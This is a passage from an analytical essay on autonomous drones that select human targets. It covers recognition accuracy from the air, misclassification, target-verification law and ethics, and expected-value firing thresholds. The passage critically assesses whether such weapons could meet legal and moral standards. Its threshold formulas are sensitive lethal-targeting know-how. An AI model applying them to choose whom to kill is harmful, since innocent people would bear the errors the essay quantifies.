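Only about 0.7% of Americans are identical twins, but many men have brothers. Fraternal twins are genetically no closer than other siblings, so the 78% to 85% range is a rough guide to ordinary brothers. The figure for brothers is probably lower, because the twins were the same age and were photographed on the same day. The twins' scores also fell somewhat with age. Software would probably confuse many pairs of brothers at this threshold, and fewer at a stricter one.

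Fine detail in the skin can distinguish even identical twins. Hanaoka and colleagues mention a 2004 algorithm that did this, but it needed at least 120 pixels between the eyes. The festival portraits have about 800, and the immigration photographs typically have about 42. Iris patterns also differ between twins, but a camera normally has to be close to the eye and use infrared light to read them. A drone circling above a courtyard is unlikely to get either kind of image.

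### From a distance and from the air

Early attempts to recognise faces from drones failed almost completely. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the previous decade, describes an algorithm that was right 99.1% of the time on ordinary photographs but 5% of the time on drone video of people who weren't cooperating with the camera. That algorithm is now obsolete, and much of the later progress has come from BRIAR, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, set up in 2021 to identify people from long range and from above.

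BRIAR's researchers use the face, gait (the way a person walks) and body shape to identify people. *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (2024) evaluated five such systems on video from up to 500 metres away and from cameras angled down by up to 30 degrees.

*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed published results. They are for FarSight, a system the team built for the programme and tested on 1,619 video tracks of 424 people, filmed from long distances or raised positions, including drones. The database also contained several hundred other people as distractors. In the first four rows below, the face was visible, though the head could be as little as 20 pixels high.

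| Evidence used | Right person accepted when checking one identity | Right person among the 20 best candidates | Right person missed in an open search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 66.4% | 80.0% | 57.1% |
| Gait | 66.3% | 93.2% | 75.9% |
| Body shape | 55.4% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| All three | 83.1% | 95.5% | 44.9% |
| All three, face hidden or unusable | 65.0% | 91.0% | 69.3% |

The first column of results uses a threshold at which the software wrongly accepts one impostor in 1,000. The second assumes that the right person is in the database and leaves someone else to choose among twenty candidates. An open search doesn't assume this, so the software must also reject people who aren't in the database. This is the closest of the three to a weapon's task, because nearly everyone a weapon's sensors pick up will be missing from its database. Even with all three kinds of evidence, FarSight missed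 the right person 45% of the time, at a threshold that produced a false match for one in every 100 people who weren't in the database.

FarSight did better when NIST tested it independently with one frontal photograph of each person on file. It missed 32%, compared with 53% and 66% for two commercial systems and 54% for one from another BRIAR team. Liu and colleagues attribute good results on this database to its high-quality, mugshot-like pictures. An attacker whose only photograph of the target is ten years old would probably do worse.

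These figures are improving quickly. FarSight's previous version missed 79% in the open search, and its gait module accepted the right person only 19% of the time. Newer systems have probably improved on the 2025 results.

Distance is harder to overcome because moving air bends and blurs the light. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) found in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* that software could recognise faces at 300 metres even through strong turbulence, but that accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond. The people in those videos were cooperating, and the cameras had long lenses. Software that restores blurred images helped FarSight only slightly, cutting the misses in one open search by face from 52.4% to 49.9%. Restoration can also add features that the real face does not have.

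FarSight also needs much more hardware than a cheap drone would normally carry. It processes seven frames a second on a workstation graphics card. A small computer like those in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage would have to run a lighter and probably less accurate program, or rely on a larger machine over a radio link that jamming could cut.

### Why laboratory accuracy does not carry over

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Face recognition works best within what Grother calls a "capture envelope", which includes a head turned no more than about five degrees from the camera. Modern algorithms can work far outside these limits. Given later pictures of Grother, including one in full profile, ten of them found his 2004 portrait among 12 million others. But a person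 who is easy to find from a bad photograph may still be easy to confuse with someone else, and for a weapon, mistaking another person for the target is worse than failing to recognize the target.

Grother shows that very small images of faces, such as one of 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high scores between different people, and that false matches increase as the head turns away from the camera. This is probably because the network has learned few distinctions between such poor images, so it gives them similar templates. A threshold that allows one false match in a million between passport photographs could therefore allow many more between images taken from a drone. Grother advises keeping such poor images away from the network. A weapon could be programmed not to compare any face below a certain image quality, but it would then often have no usable image.

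The people a weapon sees may also differ from those in the experiment that set its threshold. Grother presents results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35, using the same threshold for all of them, with a nominal false match rate of 1 in 33,000. Pairs of men born in Poland matched falsely about once in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs born in Ghana about once in 1,550. Sources disagree about the size of this effect. Klare told the Federation of American Scientists that his company sees differences of about 1.5 times between racial groups in practice, whereas NIST's tests found that ten leading systems made on average 23 times as many false matches among West Africans as among Eastern Europeans. Some of NIST's apparent false matches may be photographs labelled with the wrong name, a mistake that could be more common in some countries' records. But NIST's tests are much larger and open to inspection,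 so a weapon's designers could not safely assume the smaller figure.

A recognition test on people from many countries includes many easy comparisons, such as a Ghanaian with a Pole, so it can understate how often a drone over a single town would mistake another man for its target. Most men in the town will share the target's ancestry, and some will be his brothers or cousins.

Better field tests would help, but they are hard to run because, as Grother and colleagues point out, testers in a real operation don't know who is an impostor and may never find out. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters from 2012 to 2020, and regulators later found that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Many of the people it flagged could complain, but a man killed by a drone cannot, and if the drone recorded a match, its operators may count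 his death as a success.

### Vehicles and objects the software has never seen

Software that recognises vehicles is usually a classifier, which divides its confidence among a fixed list of types. It commonly uses the formula *p*ᵢ = e^*z*ᵢ / Σⱼ e^*z*ⱼ, where *z*ᵢ is the network's raw score for type *i*. The results always add up to 100%, even if the object is none of those types.

Suppose engineers have trained a classifier on tanks, lorries and buses, and its camera passes over a combine harvester. The harvester is large and slow, has a long unloading pipe that could pass for a gun, and gets raw scores of 6 for tank, 2 for lorry and 1 for bus. The formula turns these scores into a 98% confidence that it is a tank. This confidence depends only on how much more the harvester looks like a tank than like a lorry or a bus, so it can be high even if the harvester doesn't look much like a tank.

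Requiring high confidence before an attack would not save the farmer, because the confidence is already high. Engineers can add a category called "other", but they cannot collect examples of everything that belongs in it. They can also train the software to reject anything outside its known categories. Liu and colleagues trained FarSight's gait module this way, using people who were not in its database, and misses in an open search fell by only 2.3 points. Detection, an earlier step, can fail in a similar way. FarSight's first detector occasionally mistook traffic cones for people, so its developers used a second detector to check each result. That removed many of the errors, though two detectors trained on similar pictures could make the same mistake.

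Detectors can also make mistakes about familiar objects when the camera's position changes. Nguyen and colleagues report that two widely used detectors, trained on photographs taken from the ground, performed about 30% and 50% worse on aerial images. Engineers can reduce this gap by training on aerial images, but they must keep adding new examples as armies modify their vehicles, for example by fitting a tank with an improvised metal roof that may make it look more like a shed.

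Decoys are a different problem because their shape may match the target profile exactly. A classifier that labels a wooden missile launcher as a launcher has recognised the shape correctly but misidentified the object. An enemy usually builds decoys to make the attacker waste weapons on them, so mistaking a harvester for a tank may well be deadlier than hitting a decoy.

### How often would an alert be right?

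An example shows how these error rates affect the chance that a matched man is the target. Suppose that 10,000 men pass the drone's camera during a mission. The bomb-maker is among them with probability 0.5, and the software recognises him 80% of the time if he is, so the expected number of true matches is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of false matches is about 10. Over many such missions, 0.4 / (0.4 + 10), or about 4%, of matches would be correct. A vendor could still truthfully say that the software is 99.9% accurate at rejecting strangers. If the drone exploded at its first match, it would almost certainly kill somebody, and about 96% of the time the man it had matched would not be the bomb-maker.

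At a false match rate of one in a million, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.01, so about 98% of alerts would be right (0.4 / 0.41). This is the strongest argument that better software could solve the problem, but it assumes that the software still recognises the bomb-maker 80% of the time at the stricter threshold. That is realistic for good photographs. From long range or from the air, FarSight recognised 83% at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, which is close to the case where only 4% of alerts are right.

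FarSight's open search suggests what a stricter setting might achieve. It recognised 55% of the people in the database and gave a false match for 1% of those who were not in it. Each search covered roughly 880 stored identities, so this is very roughly one false match in 88,000 comparisons. At those rates, about 71% of the drone's alerts would be right, and it would miss the bomb-maker almost half the time. The result also depends on who lives in the town. If the nominal false-match rate is one in a million but the local men resemble one another enough to make false matches 20 times as common, the share of correct alerts falls from 98% to 67%.

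All of these figures assume that the other men are unrelated to the bomb-maker. If one of them is his brother, who is certain to pass the camera, and the software mistakes the brother for him half the time, the brother adds 0.5 expected false matches. That is 50 times as many as the other men add together at a rate of one in a million. The share of alerts that are right falls from 98% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.01 + 0.5), or about 44%.

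The 50% rate at which the software mistakes the brother for the bomb-maker is an assumption, and a stricter threshold might reduce it. If the rate were 10%, 78% of alerts would be right. But a drone watching the family's house may see the brother more often than the bomb-maker. Better performance on strangers would hardly help. Even if the software never confused two unrelated people, only 44% of alerts would be right at the 50% rate. To do much better, the drone would need evidence that distinguishes the brothers.

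## How certain must an attacker be of a target's identity?

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to check a target, and to treat a person as a civilian if doubt remains, but it does not require certainty. States disagree about how much doubt rules out an attack. Lawyers also disagree about how much of the checking a machine may do.

### The presumption of civilian status and the duty to verify

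The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, places of worship and schools. An attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using one of these for military action must presume that it is not.

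Both presumptions concern a target's status, so doubt about identity matters only when status depends on it. If the drone's operators cannot tell whether the man in the courtyard is the bomb-maker or his brother, and have no other reason to think he is a fighter, Article 50(1) protects him. The presumption for objects is narrower. It covers doubt about what the enemy is doing in a school, but it less clearly covers doubt about whether a shape in a field is a tank or a combine harvester. For that second kind of doubt, the attacker has to rely on the duty to verify.

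Article 57(2)(a)(i) sets out that duty. Anyone who plans an attack or orders one must take every feasible step to check that the targets are military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects, and have no special protection, such as that given to hospitals. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. The United States never joined the protocol, but Just Security treats Article 57 as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

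"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. New Zealand's manual tells commanders to consider what reconnaissance is available, how complete and reliable their existing information is, and how much danger their troops would face in gathering more. One draft of the protocol would have required attackers to "ensure" that a target was military. Britain objected that nobody could meet an absolute obligation, Belgium argued that the duty should concern the steps attackers take rather than the results, and the negotiators settled on feasibility. Hitting the right or wrong target therefore does not by itself prove whether the attacker complied with Article 57.

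This duty covers Sari's four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the target is in law, and individuating it. US forces failed to assess reliability properly at both Minab and Takhar. In Takhar, this also made their individuation worthless, because they confirmed a different man from the one they had assessed.

Individuation is easy to overlook because the treaty does not name it. Sari derives it from the words "the objectives to be attacked", which refer to particular people and things. An attacker who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives may still not know whether the shape on the screen is a launcher or a lorry. Courts have taken the same approach. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia examined a claim that enemy forces might have been inside Dubrovnik's Old Town when Yugoslav forces shelled it, and found no credible intelligence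 to support the claim. In a case on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required "information which has been most thoroughly verified" about the identity and activities of the person to be killed.

The duty also lasts until the attack. Under Norway's manual, troops who lose sight of a person must identify him again before they fire. Denmark's manual requires someone to keep reassessing a target on current intelligence, even if the target is on an approved list.

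### Who verifies after the weapon has left?

Sari concludes that nobody can fully verify a target at the time they switch on an autonomous weapon. An operator can decide in advance that a category of vehicle is a lawful target, but cannot single out a vehicle that no one has found yet. The duty to verify therefore continues after launch, and the weapon has to do whatever verification remains.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in promoting the Geneva Conventions, holds that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* argues that they must do so when they activate an autonomous weapon, since nobody intervenes afterwards. A commander must therefore assess every strike the weapon might carry out, whoever or whatever might trigger it, across the whole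 area and for as long as it is active, including any changes the commander could reasonably foresee. The ICRC accepts that this is possible, but only under strict limits on targets, area and time.

Sari objects that the technical tasks the ICRC lets machines do are hard to separate from the legal tasks it reserves for people. A weapon that compares a sensor image with a profile and requires a set level of confidence is already gathering information and assessing its reliability, and both are part of the legal duty. Sari's more serious objection is that if only people may individuate targets, and they cannot do so before a target appears, then every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Some lawyers accept that conclusion, but the ICRC doesn't.

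In Sari's view, Article 57 specifies who is responsible for verifying targets but not what tools they use. A weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level applies the presumption of civilian status. Whether that level is high enough is a question about the people who chose it. But Sari also holds that if people can feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine, they must do it themselves, other things being equal.

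The ICRC has a reasonable reply, though its paper does not develop it. The paper says that people must judge whether the machine's processes are "sufficient for the attack to comply". On that reading, the commander has to decide whether the weapon recognises launchers well enough to be used in this valley this week. He can do that before launch, without having to classify a launcher that nobody has seen. Sari would require much the same decision, but allows that a good enough machine could take it over, which the ICRC rules out.

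### A rocket launcher and a named man

The Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars, shows how little a machine may need to verify. It circles over an area, compares any radar signal it detects with a library of known air-defence systems, and dives at the source if they match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off. Sari regards the Harpy's share of the duty to verify as modest, because people have already decided that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and the signal it detects is what makes an object such a target.

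A weapon that searches for rocket launchers by their appearance has a harder task, because a launcher's shape is only a proxy for what makes it a lawful target. Sari imagines a similar weapon, a version of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with image recognition, that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and artillery, ranks what it finds and attacks. People still decide which categories are lawful and how close a match must be. But the weapon can pick out lawful targets only as reliably as shape indicates function, and a combine harvester with a long pipe can look like a weapon.

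The ICRC could accept an autonomous weapon that targets launchers, under tight conditions. A launcher is military by nature, so its legal status is unlikely to change between the weapon's activation and the strike. The ICRC is much more worried about weapons that target utility trucks soldiers have taken over, because fleeing civilians drive trucks of the same shape. Even an attack with a weapon meant for troop carriers would be indiscriminate if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it.

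Suppose the harvest starts the day after launch. Under the ICRC's approach, the commander should have foreseen this and either kept the mission short or not launched at all. Under Sari's, the weapon must also be able to reject a harvester as a target. A careful commander would do both, so for vehicles the two positions lead to nearly the same practice.

They differ more over the man in the courtyard, where almost everything depends on telling one person from another. The ICRC would require the commander to be satisfied in advance that anyone who could trigger the weapon is a lawful target. No commander could honestly be satisfied of that in a town of thousands that includes the bomb-maker's brother. The bomb-maker's own status might also change. He could be wounded or try to surrender, and if he is legally a civilian, he loses his protection from attack only while he takes a direct part in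 the fighting.

Sari's approach would permit the attack if the weapon were "capable of verifying targets above the threshold of doubt" and the attack's military benefit outweighed the likely harm to civilians. On the earlier figures, the courtyard drone fails the first condition, because the brother could reduce the share of correct alerts to 44%. Both approaches therefore rule out the drone for now. A sensor that could tell brothers apart would address much of Sari's concern, but the ICRC would still object to a machine judging whether a man was surrendering.

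The dispute over whether choosing the bomb-maker counts as selecting the target also affects the current UN talks. The working text of June 2026 excludes a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target". If choosing the bomb-maker meets that condition, new rules for autonomous weapons might not cover a case in which it is especially hard to tell the target from other people.

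Even when the target has been verified as lawful, an attack is illegal if the attacker expects it to cause excessive harm to civilians. Estimating that harm requires knowing where the target is and who is nearby. Sari sees three ways to handle this when a weapon chooses its own targets. The weapon can send what it detects to a person, which slows the attack. It can make the judgement itself, which almost no lawyer believes current AI can do. Or it can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful, since it would nearly always break off in a place like a family's courtyard.

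### How much doubt is too much?

The protocol does not define "doubt", and states have interpreted it very differently. Sari collects the main standards.

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| Red Cross commentary on the protocol | Even "slight doubt" obliges the attacker to seek more information |
| Britain | The target gets the benefit only of "substantial doubt" |
| Norway | The target must be more likely than not to be lawful |
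| France and Spain | The attacker must have reasonable certainty |
| United States | The attacker must have an honest, good-faith belief, and "mere speculation" is not enough |

Many lawyers reject the Red Cross commentary's standard as unrealistic. Schmitt and Widmar (2014), in *Precision and Balance in the Contemporary Law of Targeting*, point out that slight doubt almost always exists when insurgents hide among civilians. This objection would be decisive if slight doubt prohibited an attack, but the commentary only requires attackers to look for more information where feasible. On this reading, it governs when to keep looking, while most national standards govern when to fire. Spain's doctrine combines the two by requiring an attacker in doubt to seek further information until he is reasonably certain.

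Only Norway's test translates directly into a number, and it is a low threshold for killing somebody. The courtyard drone would fail the test if only 44% of its alerts were right. Without the brother, about 71% would be right at the rates estimated from FarSight's open search, and the drone would pass. But about three in ten of the men it attacked would still be somebody else. That would be hard to call reasonable certainty, and Britain would probably regard it as substantial doubt.

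The American standard is the hardest to apply to a machine because it requires an honest belief, and a machine has no beliefs. The belief must belong to whoever launches the machine, and a person can sincerely believe something on bad grounds. For example, a commander might trust a vendor's accuracy figure without knowing how few matches would be correct in a crowded town. The American manual does exclude some weak evidence, so an attacker can't target a person just because he is a man of military age.

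The test in an international manual on air and missile warfare is whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold back, with no fixed level of certainty. This test is less precise than Norway's, but the commander who trusted the sales figure would fail it, because a reasonable attacker would find out how often the alerts are right.

### Positive identification as policy

Soldiers rarely apply these legal standards directly. Their rules of engagement may require positive identification, which under NATO doctrine means "reasonable certainty" that the target is a valid military objective. In a planned attack, positive identification is usually the last check before firing, and Sari regards it as the military equivalent of individuation.

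The required level of certainty is a matter of policy. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, regard positive identification as a way of applying the law, not as proof of what the law requires. A government can therefore demand more certainty than the law does. For example, Barack Obama's 2013 guidance on counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones required near certainty that the target was present. An officer who fired with less certainty would have violated the guidance but not necessarily the law of war.

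Following the procedure does not guarantee that a strike is lawful either. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar whom Sari cites, observes that troops can sometimes obtain a formal positive identification from a single intelligence source, even when that source does not establish that the target is lawful. The phone in Takhar could have been such a source.

Governments can also withdraw a policy more easily than they can change a treaty. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a movement among military lawyers who are preparing for a large and possibly existential war. These lawyers accept the law of war but want to interpret it more narrowly and to place fewer policy limits on commanders beyond what the law requires. If engineers base a weapon's certainty threshold on current rules of engagement, a later government could lower it with a software update.

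### When the attacker is wrong

Killing the wrong person is not always illegal. In *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law*, Rosenzweig and Pacholska (2025) consider a false match that leads an attacker to kill someone other than the intended target. They see no violation on the face of it if the victim was an enemy combatant or a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting. If the courtyard drone mistook another member of the bomb-maker's armed group for him, the killing would be lawful only by chance. The drone's operators could still have broken Article 57 if they had skipped a check they could have made, because that duty concerns their conduct.

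If the victim was a protected civilian, Rosenzweig and Pacholska think the legality of the strike depends on whether the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target. They do not require perfect software, but they suggest that using face recognition that isn't reliable enough could breach a duty of care, and that a strike based on the resulting false match should count as indiscriminate. That would also make it an arbitrary killing under human rights law.

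They conclude that armed forces might lawfully use face recognition, but they assume that in most cases it adds to other intelligence and supports a soldier's decision. They dismiss a weapon that attacks on a facial match alone, with no limits of time or place, as a "highly abstract" case. The drone attack in Zaporizhzhia has made that case less abstract, although nobody has shown that any army has used such a weapon. Their argument gives little support for using the drone in the courtyard, which has no evidence beyond the facial match.

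The Minab strike is the clearest recent test of how the law treats an honest mistake. No public evidence suggests that the officers who prepared it knew the building was a school. According to Just Security, the US considers an attack lawful if the attacker reasonably believed in good faith that the target was lawful. Under that standard, the officers' belief must have been reasonable as well as honest.

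Albergotti makes the best case for the officers, arguing that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. But the officers had no doubt because they had not looked, and a presumption that applies "in case of doubt" does not protect people when the attacker never doubts that they are lawful targets. The duty to verify therefore has to require attackers to look for reasons to doubt.

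The United States could easily have checked the building, which had stood in the same place for years. Commercial satellites could photograph it without risk to any pilot, and the United States chose when to strike. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the use of data that was years out of date with doing "everything feasible", and treats the failure to verify as a violation separate from the attack on a civilian building. It also notes that a legal review would not have caught the mistake if the lawyers relied on the same old classification.

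Each group may have expected another to check. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, says that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. Relying on the software could have been reasonable if someone had tested whether it performed that check, but no public evidence shows that anyone did. On the available evidence, the mistake was honest but unreasonable, and the strike probably violated the law of war. The Pentagon's unpublished report could change that judgement if it shows that someone verified the site and had a good reason for getting it wrong.

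A violation is not necessarily a war crime. An article in Just Security argues that a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, would require proof that someone intended to attack a civilian object, so even gross negligence would not be enough. The article considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge, because a prosecutor would only have to show that an officer had a duty to check, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it.

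In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo agrees that failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. Bo thinks the failure at Minab was so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff either meant to attack civilians or knowingly accepted the risk of doing so.

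Bo's general point about evidence is sound, but the conclusion about Minab goes further than the known facts. If CNN's sources are right that senior officials ignored repeated warnings about old intelligence, those officials may have accepted a risk that some of the targets were wrong, which would be more than carelessness. But ignoring the warnings would not show that they knew this building was a school, or that they wanted to hit one. A court would also have to decide whether recklessness is enough, and Just Security's reading of the Rome Statute suggests that it is not.

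Bo also argues that if officers fed old data into an AI system, failing to set it up to check the data's age could itself violate the duty to take precautions. By the same reasoning, a commander who loads a ten-year-old photograph into a drone, or accepts a threshold that nobody has tested on local faces, may have broken the law before the drone takes off. If the drone then kills the wrong man, no soldier will have misjudged his face, so investigators will have to examine these earlier decisions.

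### How likely must it be that the person is liable?

The legal standards leave open how much risk of killing an innocent person is morally acceptable. Philosophers often discuss this in terms of liability. A person is liable to be killed if he has lost his right not to be killed, usually through something he has done, such as building bombs for use against civilians. Looking like the bomb-maker does not make his brother liable.

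The legal philosopher Adil Haque addresses the problem in the 2012 article *Killing in the Fog of War* and the 2017 book *Law and Morality at War*. His argument relies on the common moral view that killing an innocent person is much worse than failing to save one. Suppose a soldier thinks there is an even chance that the man in front of him is an attacker. If he shoots, he may kill an innocent man, and if he doesn't, he may fail to stop a murder. Since the first outcome is much worse, an even chance does not justify shooting. The soldier needs to be considerably more confident, and he should accept some danger to himself to find out more. Norway's standard would be far too low on this view.

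Haque's argument is stronger still when the weapon has no crew. A soldier at a checkpoint may have two seconds before a car reaches him, and it's hard to blame him for protecting his own life. A drone can circle until its battery runs low, and nobody dies if the enemy shoots it down. But waiting may endanger other people. If the bomb-maker escapes and his next bomb kills twenty people in a market, someone who cares only about the number of deaths might accept quite a high risk of killing the wrong man. Haque would resist this, because the innocent man in the courtyard has done nothing that would justify killing him to save the people in the market.

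The philosopher Seth Lazar gives the probability itself more moral weight. In *Sparing Civilians* (2015), he argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, on the killer's evidence, that the victim was innocent. He uses this to help explain why killing civilians is usually worse than killing soldiers, even though some soldiers have done nothing to lose their right to life. On this view, an attacker who kills the brother on the basis of a blurred image wrongs him more than one who does so on strong but misleading evidence, because the first attacker treats his life with much less care.

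This makes Lazar's view a matter of degree, which seems right about the morality. But a weapon either fires or doesn't, so someone has to turn the degrees into a rule. The number chosen for that rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Schmitt and Schauss propose that the required certainty should vary with the circumstances, and they criticise treating it as a single fixed threshold. In their framework, as Sari summarises it, the necessary certainty depends on the military advantage of the attack and the danger that a mistake would create. An attacker would need strong evidence to strike a suspected lookout in a crowded market, because the strike would gain little and might do great harm. The attacker could act on weaker evidence against a suspected missile launcher that was about to fire at a city from the desert. Sari considers this the better view and finds a similar idea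 in Haque's work and in the ICRC's guidance.

A variable threshold has advantages over a fixed one. A single level strict enough for the market would stop soldiers from defending the city, and one loose enough for the desert would endanger the people in the market. Commanders already judge how much certainty each situation requires, so a rule that allows this may be easier to enforce than one they quietly ignore.

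A sliding standard protects people least when the attacker most wants to kill the person they resemble. The lookout's brother would be fairly safe, because killing a lookout achieves little. The bomb-maker's brother would be in much more danger, although he is just as innocent. US forces killed Misto and Zabet Amanullah because they took both for men they considered important. It is not known what standard the officers applied in either case, but a rule that allowed more doubt for more important targets would have made both strikes easier to defend.

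Supporters could answer that the rule on proportionality already weighs military advantage against harm to civilians. But that rule covers bystanders near a target the attacker has verified, and here the weapon is aimed at the man in the courtyard himself. If enough military advantage could make up for doubt about who he is, an attacker could deliberately kill someone who is probably a civilian, as long as the person he might be was a valuable enough target. The presumption in Article 50(1) should prevent that.

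A sliding standard also depends on the attacker's own estimate of the harm a mistake would do, and that estimate may come from the same faulty file as the identification. At Minab, the record did not show the school, so officers who believed they were attacking an empty naval building would have expected a mistake to do little harm. Under a sliding standard, they would then have needed less certainty to attack a school full of children.

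A minimum level of certainty would remove much of this problem. Commanders could demand more than the minimum when a mistake would be especially harmful, but they could never accept less because a target was valuable. A target's importance would then be a reason to check more thoroughly, for example by sending a second drone or waiting another day, and the bomb-maker's brother would benefit from the extra checks.

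## When should the weapon fire, hold fire or look again?

A weapon may not fire when the certainty about a man's identity is below a set minimum, but that rule doesn't determine what the weapon should do instead. The drone over the courtyard can fire, leave the man alone, or look again before deciding. The best choice depends on how likely he is to be the bomb-maker, how bad each mistake would be, and whether another look would add evidence.

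### The firing threshold

Suppose that killing the bomb-maker is worth *B* and killing anybody else costs *C*, both compared with holding fire, which counts as zero. If the man in view is the bomb-maker with probability *p*, firing has an expected value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. It beats holding fire only when that value is above zero, which means

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a wrongful killing is twenty times as bad as a correct strike is good, the threshold for firing is 20/21, or about 95%. Once the bomb-maker's brother was in the town, the drone's alerts were right only 44% of the time. Firing would then have an expected value of about −10.8*B*, where *B* is the value of a correct strike, so the drone should not fire. But a 95% threshold is less strict than it sounds, because a drone that fired only when the chance of having the right man was exactly at the threshold would kill one wrong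 man for every twenty right ones.

Computer scientists study a milder version of this choice, in which a program may decline to classify a doubtful case. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) traces the idea to Bartlett and Wegkamp, who attached an explicit penalty to declining, and to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who split such a program into two functions, one that makes a prediction and one that decides whether to give it. Mozannar and Sontag later trained a classifier to learn jointly how to classify cases and which ones to pass to a person.

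Engineers can learn from this work where a threshold belongs in a program, but not what value to give it. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) computes the best threshold for robots that act when they are confident and defer when they are not. When the penalty for an error was small compared with the penalty for deferring, the best threshold let the robot act on every prediction. When the penalty for an error was twenty times as large, the robot had to defer often. The people who deploy the robot have to supply both penalties before the method can compute a threshold.

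For a weapon, choosing *C* is a moral judgment. If *C* equals *B*, the threshold is 50%, which is Norway's test. On this formula, that test suits only someone who thinks a wrongful killing is no worse than a correct strike is good. If *C* is 100 times *B*, the threshold is 99%. Someone who merely counted deaths, and was sure the bomb-maker's next bomb would kill twenty people in a market, would set *B* at twenty lives and *C* at one. The threshold would then be 1/21, or just under 5%, and the drone could fire at a man who was 95% likely to be somebody else.

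*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes leaving part of this judgment to software. The weapon would run simulations with different levels of proportionality and of protection for its own side, use the results to weight these considerations, and then decide whether to fire. In the paper's example, the sensors identify armoured vehicles with 85% precision, meaning that 85 of every 100 objects they label as targets are targets. On that evidence alone, firing would make sense only if a wrongful attack were less than about 5.7 times as bad as a correct one was good. It would be much harder for other people to object to weights that a program worked out during the mission than to a ratio that an officer had written into an order.

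Many people deny that lives can go into such a formula at all. If the man in the courtyard has done nothing to lose his right to life, then no *B*, however large, can outweigh *C*. This is a strong objection to raising *B* to lower the threshold, but a threshold is still needed. Attackers are never certain, so a person who forbids every risk of killing someone innocent has to forbid nearly all killing in war. Some pacifists accept that. Everyone else acts as though some ratio were tolerable, and to use the formula they at least have to state it. A commander could also set a minimum level of certainty by never letting the ratio fall below 20 to 1.

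### What a second look is worth

Suppose the file records that the bomb-maker is missing two fingers on his left hand. The drone's software reports missing fingers in 90% of its looks at him and in 1.8% of its looks at other men, sometimes because their fingers are curled round a cup. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the man is the target than if he is not. Here it is 0.9 / 0.018 = 50.

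To use it, the drone's software converts the probability into odds. A probability of 44% is odds of 0.44 to 0.56, or about 0.79. Multiplying by 50 gives odds of about 39 to 1, which is a probability of 97.5%. If the look shows a complete hand, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.982, or about 0.1, and the probability drops to about 7%. The test is good at telling the target from his brother because the brother was not in the accident. Nose shape would be much less useful, since both men may have inherited the same nose.

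We can work out the value of this look before the drone takes it. There is a 0.44 × 0.9 = 0.396 chance that the man is the bomb-maker and the drone detects the missing fingers and fires. There is a 0.56 × 0.018 = 0.010 chance that he is someone else and it fires anyway. The plan is therefore worth 0.396*B* − 0.010 × 20*B*, or about 0.19*B*. The first row of this table compares it with the alternatives.

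| Probability that he is the bomb-maker | Fire now | Hold fire | Look once more, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | −10.8*B* | 0 | 0.19*B* |
| 97.5% | 0.48*B* | 0 | 0.87*B* |

The chance that the man will go indoors while the drone is looking is not a reason to skip the look. At 44%, the probability is below the threshold for firing, so the drone gives up no permissible shot by waiting. Even if he got away half the time, looking would still be worth about 0.10*B*, which is better than firing or giving up. Looking can have other drawbacks, such as draining the battery or missing a better-identified target elsewhere.

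In the second row, the drone is at 97.5%, which is past the threshold, so firing is better than holding fire. But if it could check another equally telling feature, such as a limp, looking again would be worth nearly twice as much as firing at once, because a wrongful killing is so bad that even a 2.5% risk of one is worth reducing. The chance of escape matters here because waiting can forfeit a permissible shot. With these numbers, the drone should still look again unless the man is more than about 45% likely to get away in the meantime.

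The threshold therefore shows only when firing is better than doing nothing, and looking again may be better still. Similarly, under the law, an attacker who has reached the required level of certainty but could easily make one more check has not yet done everything feasible to verify the target.

### Evidence that repeats itself

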